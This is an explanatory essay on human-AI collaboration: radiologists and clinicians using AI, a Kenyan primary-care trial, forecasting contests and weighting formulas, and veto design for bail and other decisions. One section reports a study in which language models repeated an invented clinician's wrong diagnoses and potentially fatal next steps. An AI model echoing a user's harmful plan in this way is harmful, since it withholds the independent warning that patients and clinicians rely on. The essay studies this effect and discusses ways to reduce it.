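When an AI agrees with a clinician's mistake, the clinician may treat that agreement as a second opinion even though the AI draws on the same notes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured this tendency in professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both, and compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information.

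The ideal comes from Bayes' rule. Write h for what the radiologist sees in the image and a for the AI's prediction. Then

odds after seeing both = odds before × P(h, a | disease) / P(h, a | no disease).

The fraction splits into separate factors for h and a only if h and a are independent both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. This condition will rarely hold when a radiologist and an AI assess the same image.

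Suppose one patient in ten has the disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI then reports that disease is likely. On its own, this report would also multiply the odds by four. But if it was based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability is still 31%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, and believes the probability is 64%.

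Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own reading, and also gave those predictions too little weight relative to what they had seen themselves. These errors have opposite effects, but they need not cancel in any particular case. A radiologist who makes both will adjust their assessment too little when the AI's prediction adds new information, and may adjust it too much when the prediction reflects only what they had already seen.

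Showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses, but showing them the patient's history did. The AI did not have that history, so it is an example of something a physician can add. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the errors they make when using AI, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

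### Steering the AI with a wrong opinion

A clinician can also bias the AI's advice before receiving it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently, but some of its second opinions partly repeated the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, but only 3% when the AI had.

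In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a clinician's reasoning affects the accuracy of AI diagnoses. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through eight models, some at several settings, for 21 versions in all. Each version got the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, and with the reasoning of an invented clinician who had missed the right diagnosis. Compared with the case alone, the right diagnosis appeared in the AI's list 5.4 percentage points less often on average after the wrong reasoning, and 20.4 points more often after the expert's.

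Taken at face value, these averages favour telling the AI what the clinician thinks whenever the clinician's probability of being right, p, is above about 0.21, because the expected change is 20.4p − 5.4(1 − p). But the expert's list always contained the right diagnosis, so an AI could score by copying it, and the study could not separate copying from better reasoning. An AI that repeats a clinician's correct diagnosis tells them little. People want a second opinion in case the first is wrong, and a clinician who is wrong loses that warning if the AI repeats their diagnosis.

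Individual models differed widely from the averages. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points after the wrong reasoning, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost none. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 10.4 points when it answered without reasoning first and between 1.7 and 4.4 at higher settings. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the invented clinician's proposed next steps that reviewers had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at the high setting repeated 11%.

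Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times on a case and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the average rate of repeating potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure also recovered accuracy in the three models they tried it on. A simpler precaution is to get the AI's answer before telling it anything except the facts of the case. This keeps the clinician's opinion from influencing the AI, but the AI's answer can still sway the clinician. A clinician who writes down a view first may then cling to it, as the RareLens physicians perhaps did. Nobody has yet found an order that avoids both problems.

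Clinicians can give an AI new evidence as well as opinions. For example, the patient may have mentioned a symptom on the way out, or a drug may be missing from the record. An AI that changes its answer because of such facts is working properly. Lopez and colleagues tested the effect of diagnoses and plans, so their results give no reason to withhold facts.

### A trial with patients

The main evidence on what happens to patients also comes from the Kenyan clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the same 16 clinics to work with or without a newer version of the tool. Officers no longer had to ask for advice. The AI, still GPT-4o, read their notes as they entered them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with comments, which they could follow or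 ignore. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

The records improved with the AI. A panel of family physicians examined 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI, with similar improvements in treatment plans and notes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), also linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

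The patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Treatment counted as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a benefit that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

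The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the AI's most serious warnings. They judged 92% of the AI's outputs to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4% of the visits. If the panel was right, much of the good advice never reached the patient in full. This may be one reason better advice did not produce clearly better health. Another possible reason is that most primary care patients recover anyway, and some fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the consultation.

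The trial had no AI-only group, so it can only test for augmentation. It took place in a private urban network that already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. Its results may not carry over to physicians in a rich country or to stronger models.

### The dispute over supervising medical AI

In August 2026 this evidence became the subject of a public argument. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that where AI is consistently better, a physician assigned to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps much, medical work by 2030.

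Two of the four authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI, according to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026). These interests are a good reason to examine their evidence closely, but they don't make it wrong.

Most of the evidence that AI outperforms physicians comes from written or simulated cases. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. One randomised trial, however, involved patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based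 AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. The trial compared an AI with physicians on a narrow task, and doesn't show how having a physician check the AI would have changed the result.

Emanuel and colleagues base their claim that supervision does harm on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone or the best clinicians. They attribute the harm to distrust of algorithms, which seems to be strongest among experts, and to deskilling, the loss of skills that doctors no longer practise because an AI does the work. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. They also set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of the studies used older versions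 of ChatGPT. But epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced several of the models in their own evidence. Their essay therefore probably understates what AI can do today, but it offers little direct evidence about how well physicians supervise the newest models.

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejected the conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. A framework the AMA published that week lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible use of technology among a physician's lasting duties. The argument is partly about future practice, since in one AMA survey only 17% of the physicians who use AI did so to help with diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash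 over who should make clinical decisions*.

Whyte may well be right that medicine is more than diagnosis, but that doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. A hospital could keep physicians to talk with patients, take responsibility and perform procedures while leaving some diagnoses to an AI. If the association also wants physicians to correct those diagnoses, it needs evidence that their corrections help. Another physician, Vinay Prasad, wrote that it was "absolutely possible" for AI alone to do better than a doctor with AI, and that he was surprised anyone would disagree.

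In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco who co-authored the NOHARM trial, questions the evidence that AI beats physicians. He points out that efforts to improve health care have often raised a measure of good process without making patients healthier. Most studies in which AI beats physicians score a process, such as naming the right diagnosis or following a guideline. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the records improved but treatment failure did not, and asks for comparisons in real care that measure outcomes, safety and the patient's experience.

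He is right that nobody has shown that AI alone gives patients better care across these five tasks. But the Kenyan trial supports his side less than it seems to, because it found no clear benefit from giving clinicians AI advice, the arrangement the AMA favours. The officers often followed serious warnings only in part, so the result could mean either that the advice was of little use to patients or that clinicians wasted it. Only a trial with a third group, in which the AI's plan took effect by default, could distinguish between these explanations, and regulators and insurers make such a trial hard to run.

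The evidence against having physicians contribute to the answer comes mainly from written cases, and it is fairly strong for the tasks the trials covered. Evidence from patients shows that clinicians pass over much good advice, but not that leaving clinicians out would improve results. Emanuel and colleagues extend their claim to people "in (or on) the loop", but in every trial above that scored the AI alone, the physician wrote an answer to each case. So none of these trials tested a physician who only supervises, letting the AI's answer stand unless it looks dangerous.

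## What human forecasters add to machine forecasts

The medical trials did not settle how much influence a person should have when an AI is more accurate. Forecasting allows a more exact answer because a forecast is a number, such as next month's sales or the probability of a war. A physician who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis usually has to accept or replace it, but an organisation can average a person's forecast with the AI's and weight the person's forecast according to their past accuracy.

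Forecasters also find out whether they were right. Several of the medical trials needed panels of doctors to judge what a good answer was, but a forecast of how many cars a company will deliver in March can be checked against the actual number. Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

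### Adjusting sales forecasts by hand

Companies have combined machine and human forecasts for decades. Software projects a product's sales, and an employee called a demand planner then raises or lowers the figure to allow for unusual events, such as a promotion. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that planners adjusted too many of them. They suggested that halving the number of adjustments might not reduce accuracy.

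A fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

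The size of an adjustment probably reflects how much the planner knew. A planner who halves a forecast has usually heard something definite, such as that a big customer has left, while one who adds 3% may only be reacting to last week's sales. A small adjustment can do harm only if it goes the wrong way or if the forecast was already nearly right. For example, if the software forecasts 1,000 units and the company sells 1,050, any increase of less than 100 brings the forecast closer to actual sales.

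These planners were also working with weak software. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), a working paper by the same researchers, describes the usual method as a simple one that uses a single series of figures, such as a product's past sales. The software's forecasts therefore left out things the planner knew, such as a promotion planned for next month. A company can now give the promotion calendar to an AI, and a planner who then raises the AI's forecast because of a promotion counts that promotion twice.

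*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment in retail. The AI did best on its own when uncertainty was high and the forecast covered a short period, while human input helped in stable conditions and over longer periods. This newer evidence doesn't support the idea that people help most when conditions are uncertain.

### Why people want to adjust the forecast

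People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this tendency in *Algorithm aversion* (2015) and argued that people judge an imperfect algorithm more harshly than an imperfect person.

People are more willing to use an algorithm's forecast when they can change it a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were better as a result. This held even when the researchers allowed only very small changes, so people seemed to want some control but to care little about how much.

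The gain came from people accepting the algorithm, which doesn't show that their changes improved its forecasts. An organisation that can use an AI's forecast by default may therefore gain nothing from allowing changes. The evidence from the four companies also counts against a tight limit on changes, because such a limit permits the small adjustments that often did harm and blocks the large ones that tended to help.

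By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who regularly made forecasts followed the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, and both suggest that experts tend to give an algorithm too little weight when they compare it with their own judgment.

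### The best weight for a human forecast

An organisation can calculate the expert's weight from past forecasts instead of letting the expert choose it. Suppose the combined forecast gives the expert's forecast a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. Let a be the standard deviation (typical size) of the AI's errors, h the standard deviation of the expert's errors, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the expert and the AI always err together and in proportion.

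If neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, the combined forecast has an average squared error of

V = (1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah.

The best weight is the one at which a small change in w no longer reduces V. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives

−2(1 − w)a² + 2wh² + 2(1 − 2w)rah = 0,

and solving for w gives

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah).

The person's forecast should get a positive weight only if r is less than a/h. Someone who is less accurate than the AI can therefore still improve the combined forecast if their errors differ enough from the AI's.

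Suppose the person's typical error is one and a half times the AI's, so a = 1 and h = 1.5. The table shows how the best weight depends on the correlation. The AI's typical error alone is 1.00, so any error above 1.00 means the person has made the forecast worse.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the person | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
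| 0 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 7% | 1.00 (just under) | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | Below zero, so leave the person out | 1.00 | 1.19 |

If the person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's, including the person's forecast at the best weight reduces the typical error by about 7%. Giving the person any weight below about 47%, twice the best weight, still gives some improvement. Equal weighting gives the person 50%, which makes the combined forecast worse than the AI's alone.

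At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the person's forecast a weight of −24%. The person and the AI mostly make the same mistakes, but the person's are bigger. If the person's forecast is higher than the AI's, the AI's is probably somewhat too high as well, so in theory the best forecast is lower than both. Few organisations have enough past forecasts to estimate the correlation that precisely, so it is safer to leave the person's forecast out.

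The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI models, where a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on questions from a 2025 contest. The best mix took two forecasts from one model, one each from three others and none from the fifth. Another AI may therefore be able to supply the variety that a person would bring, so a human forecaster has to offer something that a cheap extra model doesn't.

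People who see the AI's forecast before making their own tend to move towards it, so their errors become more correlated with the AI's and with each other's. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd's combined forecast worse. An organisation should therefore collect the human forecasts first. Some physicians seemed reluctant to change an answer they had already written down, but this does no harm when a formula combines the two forecasts.

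The formula assumes no consistent bias, so a company with optimistic planners would first have to subtract their average optimism from their forecasts. Each update to the AI also changes the size of its errors, so a weight based on last year's model may give people too much influence this year.

### Contests between people and machines

Before modern language models existed, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. It asked research teams to build systems that combined human and machine forecasts of world events. IARPA assumed that machines could handle large amounts of data but lacked the subtler reasoning of human analysts.

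*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Ward and Galstyan, 2024) describes SAGE, a hybrid system that 1,085 people used on 398 real forecasting problems. Users could see a statistical model's forecast before giving their own. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters it had assessed as skilled, and corrected for overconfidence. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of a comparison group without machine forecasts. Augmenting human forecasters in this way was a reasonable goal when machines forecast less accurately than people.

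The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between a team of AI systems, called bots, and a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros. Both teams answer the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

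In the second quarter of 2025, the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the Pros, where zero means equal and a negative score means the Pros did better. The score rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and to −0.26 in the latest round, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94% of the time.

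Individual Pros kept an advantage over individual bots for longer. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots' forecasts therefore helped a lot, but only when Metaculus chose the bots carefully. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far worse than the team of the best ten. A median gives each member equal weight, so weak forecasters can make it less accurate.

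The Metaculus Cup ranks people and bots individually. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places in spring 2026 and an AI came third. An AI then won the summer contest, the first to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Luck plays a large part in who wins a contest with many entrants, so the near tie between the two teams is better evidence about average skill.

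The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was.

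People also contribute a lot to some of these "AI" forecasts. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the price or crowd forecast people there have already produced. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A system could score well on those questions by copying the crowd. The bots in the Metaculus team contest couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, and the contest still ended almost level, so copying the Pros can't explain that result.

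### Teams that mix people and AI

A mixed team should gain the most when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. If they are exactly equal, the formula gives each a weight of one half for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.6, the combined forecast's typical error would be 11% smaller than that of either forecast alone. In spring 2026 the Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The two teams evidently disagreed enough to make a combination worth testing, though Metaculus reported no score for a mixed team.

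Other studies have combined human and machine forecasts, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes two encouraging ones. In the first, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) showed language models the median forecast of a human crowd, and the models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better, so the models didn't make the best use of what the crowd knew.

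In the second study, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) formed groups of 2 to 16 members and found that groups with both people and language models beat groups with only one or the other. The models were more accurate individually, while the people's answers varied more, and the formula favours a mixture under those conditions. However, the groups answered questions about headlines chosen to provoke biased answers and didn't forecast events.

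*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining human and machine forecasts in a contest to predict how new ventures would perform. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single forecaster, and no pairing of a person and a model that the researchers tried, including Gemini with the best human expert, did better than Gemini alone. Adding weaker forecasters to strong ones generally made the results worse. People and models made their forecasts separately before the researchers combined them, so they might do better if they discussed the question together.

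*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a small experiment in Berkeley that compared 14 three-person forecasting teams that had a language model with 12 that didn't. The four models also answered all 30 questions alone. People's abilities predicted the mixed teams' accuracy better than the models' benchmark scores did. The teams developed their own ways of working with the AI, so the experiment can't show which way is best.

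How machine forecasts compare with human ones also depends on the kind of human crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared the average forecast of several language models with the price on a human prediction market and found that the models' Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was about twice as high. The gap remained after the study allowed for the market's fresher information. Earlier models had matched a crowd of volunteers who each answered once. Traders can respond to each other and to news, and someone who knows something unusual has a reason to bet on it.

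So people can still improve a machine forecast if they know different things and a suitable method combines their views. None of these experiments used the specialised systems that matched the Pros in 2026. As those systems improve, the best weight for the human forecast will fall unless people's errors become less like the AI's. If people's typical error grew from the same size as the AI's to 1.5 times as large, with the correlation still at 0.6, that weight would drop from 50% to 7%.

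### Who issues the hurricane forecast

Human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study the output of several computer models and then issue the official forecast themselves. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

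*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts did through 6 September of the 2026 season, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equal on storm strength. The forecasters would probably have made smaller path errors if they had issued the AI's path unchanged.

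This record is short. The Atlantic season usually peaks around 10 September, and a few unusual storms can change an average. Forecasters also had to decide how far to trust the model before they knew how the season would turn out. Besides minimizing average error, they try to avoid large swings from one forecast to the next, because people may stop preparing if the predicted path moves away from them and then back. The center may reasonably accept slightly larger errors to keep its forecasts steadier.

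The center could also make the AI's path the default, or give it most of the weight in a fixed formula, and leave forecasters to decide how to explain the danger and when to warn people. Forecasters would then need a reason to depart from the default path, such as an aircraft measurement that the model had not received. Nobody has compared this arrangement with the present one, but the center scores its forecasts after every storm and could test the new one on past seasons before adopting it.

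### A vote and the last word

Giving a person's forecast a 23% weight limits the damage it can do. If their forecast is 100 units further from the truth than the AI's, in the same direction, the combined forecast moves 23 units further away. If the same person makes the final decision, they can move it by all 100. Experts tend to trust their own judgment too much compared with an algorithm's, so they are likely to change the forecast more than their record justifies.

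A fixed weight also limits a person's influence when the person is right. Suppose an AI predicts that a customer will order 1,000 units, but the planner has just heard that the customer is bankrupt and forecasts zero. If the planner's forecast has a weight of 23%, the combined forecast falls only to 770. A fixed weight suits ordinary differences of opinion, but a planner with decisive new facts should give them to the AI so that it can make a new forecast, or have the power to stop the order.

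People also control which questions to ask, and this doesn't require them to forecast better than the AI. The most useful questions can be the hardest to check. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well it does on conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody can directly score the forecast of what would have happened under the other. A government that compares two policies has the same problem, and a good record on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that the AI's comparison is right.

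Forecasts can also change what they predict. A published warning that a bank is likely to fail may lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Harford is uneasy about the world's most powerful companies having very accurate forecasting systems, since people often use predictions to shape events. Whoever decides which forecasts to publish and who sees them first has power over the result, even without changing the forecasts.

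Harford also argues that forecasting benefits the people who do it. A planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An organisation can keep these benefits by having its staff forecast alongside the machine, while giving their forecasts little or no weight.

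Finally, someone must decide how to act on a forecast, which depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a hospital has an AI that forecasts demand for a drug and gives a probability for each possible amount. The managers decide that running one dose short is nine times as bad as having one dose left over. The best order is then the amount that has a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, chance of covering demand. The managers' value judgment changes the size of the order but not the forecast. A planner who worries about shortages and raises the sales forecast every month is making a similar judgment, but it looks like a forecasting error because it is built into the forecast.

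## Designing a veto that does less harm than it prevents

A planner who learns that a customer has gone bankrupt should be able to stop the customer's order, but the same power lets the planner stop correct orders. If planners use it badly, the veto does more harm than it prevents.

### How often a veto can be wrong

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, s the share of those errors that a person catches, and f the share of right outputs that the person overturns. In a yes-or-no task, overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one, and overturning a right answer always produces the wrong one. The effect of the person's overrides is therefore

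change in accuracy = e·s − (1 − e)·f.

For the reviewer in the invented service, who acts on half of their disagreements with the AI, s is 35% and f is 5%. The change is 0.02 × 0.35 − 0.98 × 0.05 = −0.042, the same loss of 4.2 points as before.

Setting the change to zero gives the break-even rate, the largest share of right answers a person can overturn without lowering accuracy:

f = e·s / (1 − e).

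This reviewer catches 70 errors a day, so the veto does more harm than good if they also override more than 70 of the AI's 9,800 right answers, a limit of 0.7%. They override 490 of them. The limit falls as the AI improves, even if the reviewer still catches 35% of its errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors caught per 10,000 outputs | Break-even share of right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 350 | 3.9% |
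| 98% | 70 | 0.71% |
| 99% | 35 | 0.35% |
| 99.9% | 3.5 | 0.035% |

The real limit is probably stricter than the table suggests, because as an AI improves, its easy errors tend to disappear first, leaving the ones that people also miss.

### Stopping an output without replacing it

Vetoing a yes-or-no decision replaces the AI's answer with the person's, but people can stop many other outputs without supplying a different answer. For example, a bank can hold a payment for an hour, and a company can leave an email unsent. A stop-only veto delays a correct output but doesn't make it wrong, so accuracy is a poor measure of the harm it does.

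Suppose an uncaught error costs L and a needless stop costs c. The reviewer's 70 catches save 70L a day and the 490 needless stops cost 490c, so the veto is worth having if L is more than 7c. If stopping a wrong output also costs c, because staff have to deal with it, the threshold is 8c. If a fraudulent payment costs $2,000 and holding an honest one costs $5, the reviewer saves $140,000 a day and wastes $2,450. The same judgments would lower accuracy if the reviewer had to replace each answer.

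Stopping an output is worthwhile when the probability that it is wrong exceeds c / (L + c), where L is the harm from letting a wrong output through and c is the harm from stopping a correct one. If the two harms are equal, the person should be more than 50% sure that the AI is wrong. If L is 99 times c, any probability above 1% is enough.

This argument holds only if stopping the AI does little harm, and sometimes stopping it is dangerous. Suppose an AI orders antibiotics for patients who seem to have a life-threatening infection, and a doctor can hold the order. When the AI is right, the hold leaves a very ill patient untreated. If a needless hold does even half as much harm as an uncaught error, 490 needless holds do as much harm as 245 errors, and the doctor prevents only 70. It would be safer to let the treatment start and give the doctor the power to end it. For an operation, which nobody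 can undo, waiting is usually safer.

A stopped case also still needs a decision. If the reviewer who stopped it then decides it alone, the veto replaces the AI's decision with the reviewer's and adds a delay.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A veto rule can fail if it lets the person overrule the AI whenever the person is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that this can happen even when both parties know exactly how reliable their own judgments are.

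A theorem by Peng and colleagues concerns yes-or-no questions and judges, human or machine, who give calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated judge gives a 90% chance of yes, for example, the answer is yes in 90% of such cases. A fixed rule turns the judges' probabilities into one answer. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the least accurate judge, whatever the cases are like. That is a low bar, but only rules that essentially always follow the same judge meet it. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident judge all fail in some settings.

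An invented set of 35 cases shows how this happens.

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | True answer | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes | No |

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 35 yes-or-no cases. The person gives yes a 90% chance in 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. They give yes a 40% chance in the other five, and the answer is yes in two. The person is therefore calibrated, and the AI is too. Each is right in 30 cases alone, but following whichever is more confident gives only 27 right answers. The person's confident mistakes all occur in cases where the AI disagrees. The person may know that they are right in 90% of their confident judgments without knowing how often they are right when they disagree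 with the AI, and a veto matters only in those cases.

Peng and colleagues point out one exception. A calibrated judge who is completely certain is never wrong, so following that judge is always safe. This guarantee doesn't extend to a judge who is only 95% sure. A system could therefore let the AI decide and have a person overrule only obvious errors.

Under the theorem, every other rule fails in at least some cases, but those cases may be rare. Rules can also do better if the judges' predictions are independent, or if someone has data on who tends to be right when they disagree, like the data behind the forecasting weights described earlier. An organisation that records its disagreements and their outcomes can therefore justify a wider veto than an organisation that relies on its reviewers' confidence. Real people sometimes feel certain and are wrong, so an "obvious" error should be one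 that a colleague could confirm, such as a dose above the printed maximum.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Some of the best field evidence on overrides comes from bail courts in a large mid-Atlantic US city. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes free until trial. An algorithm scores the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule it for any reason.

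*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

Angelova and colleagues couldn't count the judges' mistakes directly, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But judges worked in shifts that assigned them cases more or less at random, and some released nearly everyone. The researchers used the results of these lenient judges to estimate how often defendants would have misbehaved if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order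 would do exactly as well.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points.

Detention seriously harms the defendant, even though it may look like a cautious, stop-only veto. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and recover about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The rate of misconduct among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%, because the judges were detaining many of the wrong people. Total misconduct would still rise somewhat, since more people would be free.

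### Knowing something the algorithm doesn't

The judges who beat the algorithm overruled it at least as often as the others did, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. To find the difference, Angelova and colleagues trained new models to imitate each group of judges using only those facts. The two imitations performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitation, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked and the others added noise.

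In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. Court records showed that the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime committed while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

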